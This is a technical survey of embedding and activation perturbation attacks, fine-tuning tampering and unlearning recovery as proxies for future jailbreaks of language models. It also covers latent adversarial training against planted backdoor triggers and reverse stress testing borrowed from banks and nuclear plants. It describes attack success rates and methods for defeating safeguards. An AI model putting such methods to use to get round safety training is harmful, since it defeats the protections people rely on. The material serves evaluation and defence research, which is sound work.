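An unlimited change to the input embeddings can do anything a prompt can. Suppose two prompts have the same number of tokens and embeddings *E*(*p*) and *E*(*q*). Adding δ = *E*(*q*) − *E*(*p*) to the first prompt's embeddings gives the model exactly the same input as the second. If the attacker can also add tokens, every prompt corresponds to some perturbation, so the worst perturbation must be at least as harmful as the worst prompt. *Prefix-Tuning* (2021) used this argument for ordinary tasks, since free embeddings aren't restricted to the limited set of points that real words occupy.

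The guarantee applies to the true worst case, which a search that stops after a few hundred steps may not find. The guarantee is also less complete for changes at a middle layer, because the layers below still process the original prompt whenever the model generates another token.

A size limit can remove the guarantee altogether. Replacing one token with another requires a δ as long as the distance between their embeddings. If that distance is 1 for each token, replacing 20 tokens requires a δ of length √20, or about 4.5. With a limit of 0.5, the region contains no other prompt, only points between the tokens. *MixAT* (2025) notes that perturbed embeddings generally do not correspond to any token.

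Those points can still be dangerous. *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) reports an attack that shifts the embeddings too slightly to change the visible text. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) found that embedding attacks essentially always succeeded against every defence it tested unless a restriction weakened the attacks. It set the restriction's threshold at 0.00001 for one Gemma 2 model and 0.000002 for a larger one. Token embeddings differ by more than 0.025 in 99% of coordinate comparisons, which is over 2,500 and 12,500 times those thresholds, respectively.

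Latent-space attacks may have no counterpart in text. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) replaced a harmful embedding with the nearest real tokens and found that the attack stopped working, because the replacement changed the embedding more than the attack could tolerate.

A tight limit on the perturbation still allows attacks that no prompt can carry out, and it excludes prompts that use different words, so it does more than make the test milder. If the limit is loose enough to include those prompts, every model may fail, as it would against an unlimited attacker.

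Using one perturbation for many requests narrows the test further. Che and colleagues perturbed the tokens of a fixed sentence placed before every biology question, either at the embeddings or at layer 5. With a loose enough limit, the embedding perturbations would include any replacement text of the same length, but not a jailbreak that rewrites each question differently.

*Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) gives another reason for doubt: added perturbations explore only straight-line directions near the original activations, whereas real jailbreaks probably lie on a complicated curved surface. However, adding a vector can turn any state into any other, because the difference between two states is itself a vector. The search is limited by the cap on the perturbation's size and the small number of directions it tries.

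Results from training defences are mixed too. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) derives a bound under which training against larger embedding perturbations gives more protection from jailbreak text. But *SecPO* tested six ways of training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against embedding attacks, and none did better than training on fixed examples of malicious text.

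### When the attack writes the answer

In 2023, Fort measured how much text an attacker can dictate by changing a model's activations. He chose a sequence of tokens at random, so that all the information about it had to come from the perturbation, and searched for a perturbation that would make the model produce exactly that sequence. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, changing the activations of a single token could dictate more than 100 tokens of output. Replacing words is far less effective than changing activations. In a model with 70 million parameters, controlling one output token took about 8 tokens of text or 1/24 of one token's activations.

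His results fit a simple formula:

*t* = κ*fa*/*n*

Here *t* is the number of output tokens the attacker can dictate, *a* is the number of tokens whose activations the attacker changes, and *f* is the fraction of each token's activations that the attacker controls. The same perturbation has to work on *n* prompts at once, each with its own target. The constant κ depends on the model and was about 120 for the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

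A perturbation can supply the answer itself, which is a serious problem for tests of unlearning. Suppose an evaluator searches for a perturbation that makes a model answer one multiple-choice question about pathogens correctly. The search uses the correct letter as its target, so success shows only that the perturbation can encode that letter, and the model may know nothing about pathogens.

Che and colleagues therefore used universal perturbations, each optimised on 64 held-out questions to work for any question. Sharing a perturbation reduces its control over each answer, but the formula suggests that it could still control every answer letter. Across Fort's eight models, κ ranged from about 1/48 to 1/15 of the number of dimensions, or roughly 85 to 280 for a model with 4,096. Divided among 64 questions, that leaves about 1 to 4 tokens each, which is enough for the letters. The estimate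 is rough because Fort tested at most 8 prompts at once, and limiting the perturbation's size would reduce it.

Scoring the perturbation on questions not used in the search rules out answer-forcing, because the perturbation can't contain the answers to those questions. At most it could make the model favour one letter, which adds little to its score if the correct answers are spread evenly across the letters.

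Forcing matters less when the harmful answer is long, because embedding attacks usually aim for an agreeable opening, such as a promise to provide a guide, and the model has to write the guide itself. The evaluator then has to grade the guide. One measure that Schwinn and colleagues used counts any reply without a refusal phrase as a success, so even nonsense can count. On this measure, attacks optimised separately for each request succeeded on at least 99.4% of requests, counting a success at any stage of the search. These lenient counting rules may partly explain why an embedding attack looked much weaker when Hossain and colleagues graded the content of the answers.

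The universal attacks are better evidence. A single perturbation, found by searching on half of the harmful requests, succeeded on close to 100% of the other half by the same generous count.

### Measuring perturbations against natural activations

A direct test of an open-weight model need not exclude unnatural activations, because an attacker wouldn't care whether they were natural. In a proxy test, a size limit should keep the perturbed activations near states that prompts could produce, but limiting the perturbation's raw length does this poorly. Activations generally grow longer from layer to layer, so a length limit of 6 allows a larger relative change at an early layer than at a late one.

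Directions within a layer differ too. Suppose natural activations have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another. A perturbation of length 1 is a tenth of a standard deviation in the first direction and ten standard deviations in the second. The Mahalanobis distance used for economic scenarios takes account of this. The limit becomes

√(δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ) ≤ *k*

where Σ is the covariance matrix of natural activations at that layer. In the linear approximation, the largest possible rise in the harm score is then *k*√(*g*ᵀΣ*g*). The square root is the standard deviation of the score across natural activations, so a limit of *k* = 3 lets the attacker raise the score by three times its normal variation. This is much easier to interpret than a length of 6.

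*reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying models that score other models' answers, already measures distance this way and flags altered activations more than 2 units from the natural average. This limit has the same dimension problem as the bank tests. With 4,096 dimensions, ordinary activations typically lie about 64 units from the average, so a limit of 2 would flag nearly all of them. An evaluator who limits the distance of *h* + δ should set the limit by measuring natural activations that weren't used to estimate Σ.

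Even a well-chosen limit on Mahalanobis distance lets in unnatural activations. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as natural ones, so Mahalanobis distance can't separate the two groups. But natural activations usually became longer as they passed through later layers, while artificial ones often shrank. At the best layer of each of three models, ranking by this change in length placed a random natural activation above a random artificial one 96.5% to 99.7% of the time.

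Later layers then partly corrected the artificial activations, which gradually began to behave like natural ones. Finlayson and colleagues describe latent space as a cluster of basins that pull activations in. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, they found one basin for refusal and another for compliance. Pushing a single token's activations into the refusal basin made the model refuse a harmless request. A perturbation may therefore have little effect until it crosses a boundary between basins, then change the model's behaviour abruptly. An unnatural perturbation may also leave activations in a region that ordinary responses occupy.

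Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, pulled steered activations back towards natural ones. They trained a second network on a billion natural activations, then added noise to a steered activation and used the network to remove it. With this correction, the steered model wrote more fluently at the same strength of effect. The método also worked when they steered a Llama model towards an evil persona, so at least some of that behaviour doesn't depend on the activations being badly distorted. An evaluator could apply the same correction to a harmful perturbation and check whether the harm survives. But the network handles one token at a time, so it can't be used to judge whether a whole sequence of activations is natural.

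A perturbation also isn't realistic just because it looks natural at the layer where it is applied. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes harmless departures from natural activations, which don't affect later layers, from "pernicious" ones, which activate pathways the model never normally uses.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether distance from natural activations can identify interventions that work through hidden pathways. They planted hidden pathways in four language models that were inactive on every test prompt, so they knew which of 1.4 million interventions relied on them. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", distance to the nearest natural activation did worse than guessing, because the interventions that worked through a hidden pathway tended to be closer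 to natural activations. Interventions they optimised for success were especially likely to use the hidden pathways, which is worrying because worst-case perturbations are also found by optimisation.

Liu and Chen got better results with a check on later layers, in which they held each later neuron within its natural range and measured how much of the model's decision disappeared. This identified the hidden pathways well when single neurons had left their natural range, but much less reliably when only the combination was unusual. Nobody knows how common such pathways are in ordinary models. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their natural range, but for one type of intervention in Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did.

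Nearly all of this work comes from researchers who study how models compute, and safety evaluators have made little use of it. The tests of safety behaviour described above limit the perturbation's raw length, match a mean and standard deviation, or set no limit. A practical first step would be to measure how far each of a set of jailbreak prompts known to work moves the activations from those of the plain request, then choose a size limit from the range of those distances.

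## Whether latent-space tests predict future attacks

A perturbation that no outsider could apply can still be a useful test if the models it breaks most easily are also the ones that future prompts will break most easily. Che and colleagues ran the main experiment on this question. Their results support tampering tests in general, but the support is weaker for latent-space perturbations than for some simpler kinds of tampering.

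### The argument from safety factors

The case for testing with unrealistically strong attacks comes from engineering. Che and colleagues cite Clausen, Hansson and Nilsson (2006), in *Generalizing the safety factor approach*, who describe safety factors as a way of avoiding failure in many fields, above all structural design and toxicology. Clausen and Cantwell (2007), in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, discuss a rule for structures that in its simplest form is

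γ_S × *S* ≤ *R* / γ_R

Here *S* is a high estimate of the load, such as a level the load stays below 95% of the time, and *R* is a similarly cautious estimate of the structure's strength. The safety factors γ_S and γ_R are at least 1. With a load of 100 tonnes and factors of 1.5 and 1.2, the structure must be strong enough for 180 tonnes. Hansson (2006) points out in *Safe Design* that engineers also use safety margins against dangers that can't be assigned a meaningful probability. Attacks that nobody has invented yet are one example.

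Applied to AI models, the argument has three steps:

1. A latent-space attack is stronger than any prompt an outsider will find.
2. A model that withstands a stronger attack also withstands weaker ones.
3. A model that passes a latent-space test is therefore safe from prompts.

Step 1 holds for the best unlimited perturbation of the embeddings, but not necessarily for the one an evaluator's search finds. The developers of CYGNET, Gray Swan's defended version of Llama 3 8B, reported that an attack on its embeddings succeeded on 7.9% of harmful requests. Li, Han and colleagues (2024) found in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* that experienced testers succeeded on 70.4% by holding ordinary conversations with the model. The embedding attack should have been stronger, but it succeeded far less often. The set-ups may have differed, so the two figures aren't strictly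 comparable.

Step 2 depends on what Clausen and Cantwell call a monotonicity assumption. In toxicology, this means a larger dose is at least as likely to cause harm as a smaller one. Attacks, unlike doses, have no fixed order of strength. In *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation*, Zhou and Wang (2026) found that the strongest attacks before a defence adapted were not always the strongest afterwards.

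Proxy tests resemble toxicology more than structural engineering, because toxicologists test on one species to protect another. They take the largest dose that causes no observed harm in animals and commonly divide it by 10 for the difference between animals and people, then by another 10 for people who are unusually sensitive. If mice tolerate 100 milligrams per kilogram, the limit for people becomes 1 milligram per kilogram. Evaluators of AI models have no agreed factor for converting results on perturbations into predictions about prompts, and would need experiments like the one by Che and colleagues to estimate it.

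Even if both premises were true, only a pass would be very informative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all models can be broken by at least one prompt, and that all of these fail the latent-space test, along with 90% of the other models. A pass would prove that no prompt can break the model, but only 5% of models would pass. A failure would raise the chance that a prompt can break the model from 50% to only about 53%.

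Current models mostly fail latent-space tests, and those in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* could distinguish between defences only when the embedding attacks were weakened. Limiting the size of the perturbation helped little, because successful attacks barely moved the embeddings. The researchers instead let the attacker change only some of the numbers in each embedding, for example 112 of the 3,584 in Gemma 2 9B. This restriction makes the test better at distinguishing between models, but it also gives up the safety-factor argument, since an attacker with so little control may be weaker than one who can write any prompt.

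### Ranking models and estimating the worst case

A proxy test can rank models by vulnerability, or it can give a cautious upper estimate of how vulnerable each one is. Suppose future prompts will succeed on 10%, 20% and 30% of requests to three models. A test that scores them at 1%, 2% and 3% ranks them correctly but understates the danger tenfold. Scoring all three at 100% would avoid understating the danger, but the test then couldn't rank them.

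Choosing between two defences requires the ranking, while deciding whether a model is safe enough requires the upper estimate. A more severe attack usually improves the upper estimate, but it can spoil the ranking by pushing every model's score towards the maximum.

### An experiment with 65 models

Che and colleagues used eight unlearning methods to suppress Llama-3-8B-Instruct's knowledge of biology relevant to weapons. They saved eight versions of the model during training with each method and added one published by other researchers, for a total of 65. They measured the remaining knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test on which the original model scored 70% and guessing would score about 25%.

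They attacked the models in 11 ways. Five of the attacks used prompts: three came from programs that search for effective strings of tokens, one from a language model that wrote and revised its own attempts, and one from the researchers themselves. The six tampering attacks were:

- a perturbation of the embeddings
- a perturbation of the activations at layer 5
- pruning 15% of the weights
- harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text
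- LoRA fine-tuning on biology papers
- fine-tuning of all the weights on biology papers

No unlearning method had trained a model against the prompt attacks, so these held-out attacks could stand in for future ones. For each attack, Che and colleagues recorded how much the WMDP-Bio score rose. When comparing attacks, they gave more weight to models that had lost the biology knowledge while keeping their general ability.

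Models that were more vulnerable to embedding perturbations, latent perturbations, pruning or harmless fine-tuning also tended to be more vulnerable to prompts. Che and colleagues used principal component analysis, which summarises many related measurements with a few combined scores. Three scores accounted for 89% of the variation across the 11 attacks. If the attacks had been unrelated and equally variable, three scores would have accounted for about 27%.

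Correlations between pairs of prompt attacks were nevertheless high, ranging from 0.78 to 0.97, while correlations involving tampering were generally weaker and more varied. An evaluator who can run several different prompt attacks therefore has a good idea of how well a similar one would work.

Fine-tuning on biology papers gave the best upper estimate. On 64 of the 65 models, the stronger of the two fine-tuning versions raised the score at least as much as the best of the five prompt attacks. This result applies only to fine-tuning, not to latent-space attacks.

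Fine-tuning also took very few steps. A single step on 64 excerpts raised the score by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. Within 16 steps, fine-tuning recovered more than 30 points for every method that had left the model useful, although the paper's list of settings also includes some runs of 25 and 50 steps. The excerpts in the single-step test came from biology papers without hazardous content, so they are very unlikely to have supplied the knowledge that the methods had supposedly removed. Most of it must still have been in the weights. By comparison, each latent-space attack took 600 forward and 600 backward passes through the model, and one of the prompt searches took at least 5,120 forward passes.

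### How much tampering adds to prompt tests

Che and colleagues also tested whether tampering tests help an evaluator who has already tried some prompts. They predicted each model's worst result under any prompt attack from its results under four other attacks, and checked the predictions on unlearning methods left out when fitting the formula. The best predictions had a correlation of 0.77 with the true result when all four were prompt attacks, and 0.83 when the four could include tampering attacks. This increased the variation explained from about 59% to 69%.

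Part of the gain may come from having more combinations to choose from. With one prompt attack left out at a time, there are 5 ways to choose four attacks from the remaining prompt attacks and 330 ways to choose four from all the remaining attacks. The 330 combinations include the 5, so the best of the 330 can't be worse than the best of the 5.

Che and colleagues give a reason the gain might instead be an underestimate. The two most effective prompt attacks were very similar, with a correlation of 0.88, so each was easy to predict from the other. A really new attack might not resemble any known one, and evaluators would then need tampering tests more. Both points are reasonable, and the experiment can't show which matters more. Tampering consistently improved predictions of the worst result under prompt attacks, but not of the average result.

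### An attack that most of the researchers had never seen

The five prompt attacks were all well known, so they are imperfect substitutes for future attacks. For a harder test, co-authors from the UK government's AI Security Institute ran a private attack that the rest of the team couldn't see.

Fine-tuning remained a fairly good upper estimate and was at least as strong as the private attack on 60 of the 65 models. The correlations became weaker, though Che and colleagues report that pruning and harmless fine-tuning still had a clear relationship with the private attack. They do not report one for embedding or latent perturbations.

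In a further test, described in an appendix, the Institute measured the models' knowledge with its own biology evaluation instead of WMDP-Bio. Scores on the two evaluations had a correlation of 0.64. Che and colleagues subtracted the part of the Institute's score that WMDP-Bio could predict and checked whether tampering results correlated with the remainder. Again, only pruning and harmless fine-tuning showed more than a weak correlation. Che and colleagues conclude that tampering can be informative about new attacks but not necessarily about different tasks.

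This fits poorly with the idea that a more extreme test predicts the future better, because the two kinds of tampering that did best don't target the suppressed knowledge. Deleting some weights or training on Wikipedia text may measure how easily any disturbance reverses unlearning, whereas an optimised perturbation may find a weakness that only perturbations can exploit. That explanation is a guess, but the two tests need little enough compute that any evaluator can run them alongside a latent-space search.

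### Why the correlations may be too high

All 65 models come from one base model, and 64 are snapshots from eight training runs, so they provide much less independent evidence than 65 unrelated models would. Che and colleagues acknowledge that the data points aren't independent and treat their *p* values only as a rough guide.

Snapshots can also create a correlation by themselves. Suppose the original model scores 70% on the biology test, and two later versions score 60% and 30%. An attack that recovers half of the lost knowledge raises their scores by 5 and 20 points. A different attack that recovers a quarter raises them by 2.5 and 10. The second version seems more vulnerable to both attacks, and the gains are perfectly correlated, but only because it had lost more knowledge that could be recovered. Giving less weight to models that had unlearned little reduces this problem but may not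 remove it.

Comparing finished models avoids most of this problem. The table lists the best version from each unlearning method, with its WMDP-Bio score and its score out of 10 on a conversation test.

| Method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 1.3 |
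| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 7.1 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 7.1 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% | 7.8 |

TAR withstood tampering best, but it had damaged the model so badly that the model could hardly hold a conversation. Gradient difference had the same problem. Of the six methods that left a usable model, four ended between 64% and 66% after tampering. An evaluator who saw only the post-tampering results would learn that unlearning can't withstand fine-tuning, but little about which method to prefer.

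The methods also rank differently against tampering than against prompts. Representation rerouting did best against prompts among the usable methods but second worst against tampering. Across all eight methods, the rank correlation between the two columns is about −0.16, or practically no relationship. Eight methods are too few to rule one out, and the most damaging tampering was usually fine-tuning rather than a latent-space attack. But these are the versions a developer would consider using.

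The table also helps interpret the result for 64 of 65 models. An evaluator could get an upper estimate without running any attack by assuming that unlearning had achieved nothing and that the model could still answer 70% of the questions correctly. This estimate is higher than the best prompt result for every method in the table, and fine-tuning usually gives a figure only slightly below it. For representation rerouting, the fine-tuned score was 38 points above the best prompt result, so it would be a very pessimistic forecast for a model that outsiders can only prompt.

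### Refusals

Che and colleagues repeated the experiment with nine versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this time measuring how often the models complied with harmful requests. Eight were standard or specially trained to refuse, and one was trained to comply with everything.

Success with tampering did not clearly correlate with success with the five prompt attacks. With nine models, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate one. Fine-tuning was more successful than the best prompt attack on every model except the one that already complied with everything.

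The tampering results correlated well with Cascade, a private multi-turn conversational attack from Haize Labs. But tampering was usually no stronger than Cascade, so it no longer gave a reliable upper estimate. Tampering may therefore rank models' vulnerability to new conversational attacks reasonably well while understating how well those attacks work, though nine models aren't enough to be confident about either.

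### A cheaper way to rank models

In *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (2025), Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues tested the idea on a more varied set of 33 small open models, from families including Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen. They attacked each model with six prompt methods, which tried 727 prompts for each of 300 harmful requests, and counted a request as a success if any prompt worked. They then checked how well three quick tests predicted the result: an embedding attack, a plain request, and a request with the start of a compliant answer filled in.

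Plain requests ranked the models best, with a rank correlation across model families of 0.94 with the full set of attacks, compared with 0.90 and 0.79 for the other two tests. This is surprising because most models complied with fewer than 5% of plain requests. Evidently, small differences in those rates were enough to rank the models by robustness.

The embedding attack ranked models better when there were fewer than 50 requests, and at any number of requests its success rate had a more linear relationship with that of the full attacks. The ranking advantage arises because a model that complies with 1% of plain requests will refuse all of a random set of 50 about 60% of the time, and will then look the same as a model that never complies. With 300 requests, this happens only about 5% of the time. As models become harder to break, evaluators will need more plain requests, so embedding attacks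 could become more useful for ranking.

The full set of attacks took an average of 1,731 seconds per request on one high-end chip, compared with about 5 seconds for an embedding attack and about 1 second for a plain request. Beyer and colleagues therefore support latent-space tests as a fast way to compare models, but they give no reason to skip the plain requests.

### What human testers found

All six prompt methods in that experiment were automated or used fixed templates, and none involved a conversation with the model. Li and colleagues compared automated attacks with human testers, who had up to 30 minutes for each attempt and could talk to the model over several turns. The table gives success rates on 240 harmful requests for three defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. All three were among the nine in the refusal experiment. An automated success means at least one of six automated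 attacks worked.

| Defence | Automated attacks | Human testers |
|---|---|---|
| Representation rerouting | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| Latent adversarial training | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DERTA | 68.3% | 87.9% |

The automated attacks ranked these three models in the same order as the human testers did, but their success rates were 20 to 65 percentage points lower. The rankings can also differ. CYGNET had withstood automated attacks better than representation rerouting, but the human testers broke it more often. Li and colleagues warn against using automated results as a proxy for human ones.

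The human testers also recovered knowledge from a model that had undergone RMU, one of the eight unlearning methods above. They spent 240 hours on it, and their success rate on the 43 questions was 25.6 percentage points higher than that of all six automated attacks combined. In the experiment by Che and colleagues, the best prompt attack raised the RMU model's score by only 8 points, while fine-tuning raised it by 31. Fine-tuning might also have given a good upper estimate of the human testers' success, but nobody can tell from these figures because the two studies used different kinds of questions.

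### Training models to withstand perturbations

If latent perturbations are a good substitute for future attacks, training a model to withstand them should protect it from attacks the developer has never seen. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) tested this prediction in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*. They reasoned that a harmful behaviour may be hard to trigger with any known input but easier to trigger by perturbing the model's activations, so training against such perturbations could remove the behaviour without anyone finding an input that triggers it. They say they weren't trying to stop an attacker with access to the activations.

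The clearest success was with an image classifier tested against 18 kinds of attack that its training had not included. Casper, Schulze and colleagues compared how well each training method combined accuracy on ordinary images with resistance to these attacks. Perturbing the activations during training improved this combined measure 68% more than perturbing the images did. With a text classifier, the advantage was only about 1%.

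Results for the language model Llama-2-7b-chat were mixed. Casper, Schulze and colleagues planted hidden triggers that made the model produce nonsense, then tried to remove this behavior by training without the triggers. Perturbing the activations worked better than perturbing the embeddings with one dataset and worse with another, and some settings strengthened the response to the triggers. The method was also sensitive to the choice of layer, and they found no principled way to choose the size of the perturbation. Scaling it to each neuron's normal range made no clear difference.

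They didn't test jailbreaks, but later researchers did. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) introduced a targeted version, in which the perturbation pushes the model towards a particular harmful answer instead of just away from the right one. *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration* (2025), which proposes a rival defence, compares both versions under several attacks. The table gives some of the attacks' success rates.

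| Attack | Original version | Targeted version |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised string of tokens | 1% | 1% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 2% | 1% |
| Prompts revised by another model | 30% | 13% |
| Adaptive attack | 75% | 30% |

The low rates at the top are evidence for a link between perturbations and prompts, because the defence trains the model on perturbations rather than jailbreaks. The link is much weaker for an adaptive attack, and future attackers can adapt to any defence they know about. The human testers' 75.4% is further evidence that protection against known automated prompts can disappear when someone tries a different attack.

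Training against one kind of latent attack can make another kind more effective. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) compared three versions of Llama 2 7B. For each, they found the direction in the activations that best separated harmful from harmless requests and removed it while the model ran. The version trained against latent perturbations then refused 16.9% of harmful requests, compared with 20.4% for the standard model and 38.1% for the version trained against embedding perturbations.

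The training seems to have concentrated refusal in fewer directions, which made it easier to remove. Two directions accounted for about 75% of the difference between harmful and harmless requests, compared with less than 55% in the other versions. But the same model was slightly more resistant to attacks using a direction taken from one of the other models. An evaluator who reused an old attack would have concluded that the defence helped, while fitting the attack to the new model would have led to the opposite conclusion. Evaluators therefore have to repeat the latent-space search for every model, including each new version.

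### Whether attacks exploit the same weakness

A correlation is more likely to hold for new attacks if the test and the attacks exploit the same weakness. Che and colleagues take the 89% figure as a sign that different attacks work through related mechanisms, but they note that the similarity between tampering and prompts may be limited. They cite *No Two Devils Alike* (Leong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), which examined the internals of Llama-2-7B-Chat after two kinds of fine-tuning.

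One attack used 10 examples of complying with harmful requests. The other used 10 examples that gave the model a new identity and taught it to begin its answers by introducing itself. Both raised the model's harmfulness from nearly 1 to about 4.5 on a 5-point scale, so they would have scored about the same on a test that measured only severity.

The two attacks affected the model differently. Before either attack, activations from about layer 14 onwards differed clearly between harmful and harmless requests. Training on harmful examples disrupted this signal after layer 19. The identity attack left the signal almost intact, but the model still complied with harmful requests. When Leong and colleagues started the model's reply with a refusal, the model with the new identity was also more likely to abandon the refusal and give unsafe content.

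This study tested one old model and two kinds of fine-tuning, so it isn't direct evidence about perturbations or prompts. But it shows that attacks can cause equal harm in different ways. A defence that strengthened the model's recognition of harmful requests might help against the fine-tuning that disrupts recognition but not against the identity attack. Two tests that agreed on earlier models could then disagree on the defended one.

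The same could happen with newer models in general. Most of the models in these experiments have fewer than ten billion parameters, and the main experiment used only variants of a single model released in 2024. Nobody has published a comparable test on models as capable as the best ones of 2026. A developer could run one by saving several versions of a model during safety training and recording how well each withstands perturbations, pruning and harmless fine-tuning. After release, the developer could try every newly discovered jailbreak on all the saved versions, which would test them against real future attacks instead of old ones used as stand-ins.

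## Reverse stress testing: finding where safety behaviour breaks

The Booster defence withstood TamperBench's weak attack but not its full one, and nobody knows where between the two it started to fail. A reverse stress test would look for that point. Bank supervisors and nuclear regulators already use such tests, and they have run into several problems that evaluators of AI models will also face.

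### How banks test to failure

The Prudential Regulation Authority is Britain's main bank supervisor. *Reverse Stress Testing* (2015), a chapter of its rulebook, requires a bank to test its business plan "to failure". The bank must identify a range of circumstances that would make the plan unviable and assess how likely they are. If the risk of failure is higher than the bank is willing to accept, it must take steps to prevent or reduce that risk. Senior managers or the board must review and approve the test at least once a year.

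The PRA's explanation of the rule, *Reverse stress testing* (2023), places a bank's failure at the point where the market loses confidence in it and it can't carry on its business, for instance because other firms refuse to deal with it. This may happen well before the bank has used up its capital.

A model's safeguards can also become useless long before it stops refusing altogether. Suppose a tampered model still refuses 60% of harmful requests, and each attempt is independent. Someone who asks three times has a 78% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.6³). An evaluator who defined failure as no refusals at all would overestimate how much tampering the safeguards can withstand.

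The European Banking Authority writes common standards for bank supervisors in the EU. Under its 2018 stress testing guidelines, banks likewise start from a chosen outcome, such as the point at which their business model stops being viable.

The outcome can also be milder than failure. In 2026 the European Central Bank (ECB) ran a reverse stress test on geopolitical risk at 110 banks. Each bank had to describe a crisis that would reduce its main capital ratio by at least 3 percentage points, for example from 12% to 9% (ECB, *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks*, 31 July 2026). The banks could not assume new government support. The ECB based the 3-point figure on losses over the past 15 to 20 years. In years when an EU country's banks lost capital, the median loss was about 2.25 to 2.5 points. About a fifth of the banks chose a target above 3 points.

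The banks wrote very different scenarios, involving wars, supply disruptions, sanctions, political instability and cyberattacks. About a quarter included a Middle East conflict and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. In *Crisis?*, Pielichata (2026) criticises the exercise for missing the strait and reports that some banks focused mainly on tariffs. The ECB responds that it asked each bank for the scenario most relevant to it, which is not necessarily the most likely one. Even so, people running a reverse test find only the causes they think to look for.

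Some banks needed much larger shocks than others to lose the 3 points. The ECB suggests that such a bank may have few risks, or that its models may react too little to the shocks. The second explanation would be worrying, and in some cases the models did show loan losses falling when they should have risen. An evaluator faces the same ambiguity when an AI model withstands an unusually large attack budget, because the defence may be good or the evaluator may have set up the attack badly.

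Banks also had to say how they would respond to the crisis. The ECB found some of the plans too optimistic. For example, 40% of banks would sell loans or other assets, which works less well when many banks try it at once.

The ECB won't use the results to adjust its guidance on how much extra capital each bank should hold, although weaknesses in how a bank carried out the test could affect its capital requirements. This is a sensible way to encourage honest answers. AI developers would have a reason not to search hard for a low break point if a regulator penalised them for reporting one.

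### Cliff edges in nuclear plants

After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, EU leaders called for a safety review of every nuclear plant in the EU. ENSREG, a group of European nuclear regulators, designed the tests for this review with the European Commission's support. Each operator had to work out how its plant would respond to extreme earthquakes and floods, and to the loss of electrical power and cooling.

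World Nuclear News' *Terrorism thrown out of nuclear 'stress tests'* describes how operators started from the least favourable conditions and assumed that the plant's protections failed one after another. They looked especially for "cliff edges", where a small worsening of conditions has a disproportionate effect. One example is the point at which backup batteries run out. A plant that has lost all other power can keep essential equipment running until then, but afterwards a complete blackout is inevitable.

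The European Commission's *Comprehensive risk and safety assessments ("stress tests") of nuclear power plants* (2012) covers 132 reactors. The results included how much time operators would have to restore safety functions after losing all electrical power or the main means of removing heat, which is more informative than a pass or a fail. At four reactors, they would have had less than an hour. National regulators found no technical reason to close any plant, but the tests identified hundreds of improvements, estimated to cost €10 billion to €25 billion in total.

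Finding the cliff edges proved difficult. *Developing stress tests to improve the resilience of critical infrastructures* (Galbusera, Giannopoulos and Ward, 2014) reports that countries mostly used similar probabilities to choose the earthquakes and floods that a plant should withstand. But only a few showed how much more severe an event could be before the plant reached a cliff edge. Others said that their margins were sufficient without giving details. Partly for this reason, ENSREG (2012) recommended common guidance on measuring margins.

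Galbusera and colleagues also note that operators have an interest in overestimating their margins. National regulators therefore reviewed the operators' reports, and international teams reviewed the regulators' reports. AI developers who test their own defences have the same interest, but their results usually don't go through these two layers of review.

The tests did not specifically cover terrorism. France, Britain and other countries objected on national security grounds, and a separate group reviewed security practices without assessing individual plants. But as Galbusera and colleagues explain, the part on loss of power and cooling applied whatever the cause. A plant's batteries last equally long whether a flood or a saboteur cut the supply. Similarly, an evaluator can measure how much fine-tuning a model withstands before asking who would carry it out.

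### The smallest budget that breaks a model

Let *a* be an attack, *b*(*a*) its budget, *H*(*a*) the harmfulness of the tampered model and *U*(*a*) its capability. A forward test fixes a maximum budget *B* and solves

max over *a* of *H*(*a*), subject to *b*(*a*) ≤ *B* and *U*(*a*) ≥ *u*

where *u* is the lowest capability that the utility constraint allows. A reverse test instead fixes a level of harmfulness, *h*, and solves

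*b*\* = min over *a* of *b*(*a*), subject to *H*(*a*) ≥ *h* and *U*(*a*) ≥ *u*

The solution, *b*\*, is the break point.

A larger budget allows every attack that a smaller one does, so the worst harmfulness never falls as *B* grows. The break point is the smallest *B* at which the worst harmfulness reaches *h*. An evaluator can therefore find it by running forward tests at different budgets.

This reasoning applies to the best attack within each budget but not to a single training run. A run may break the safeguards by step 500 while leaving the model capable, then damage the model so much by step 2,000 that it no longer satisfies the utility constraint. The evaluator should therefore score the model at several points during the run and count the worst result up to *B* steps.

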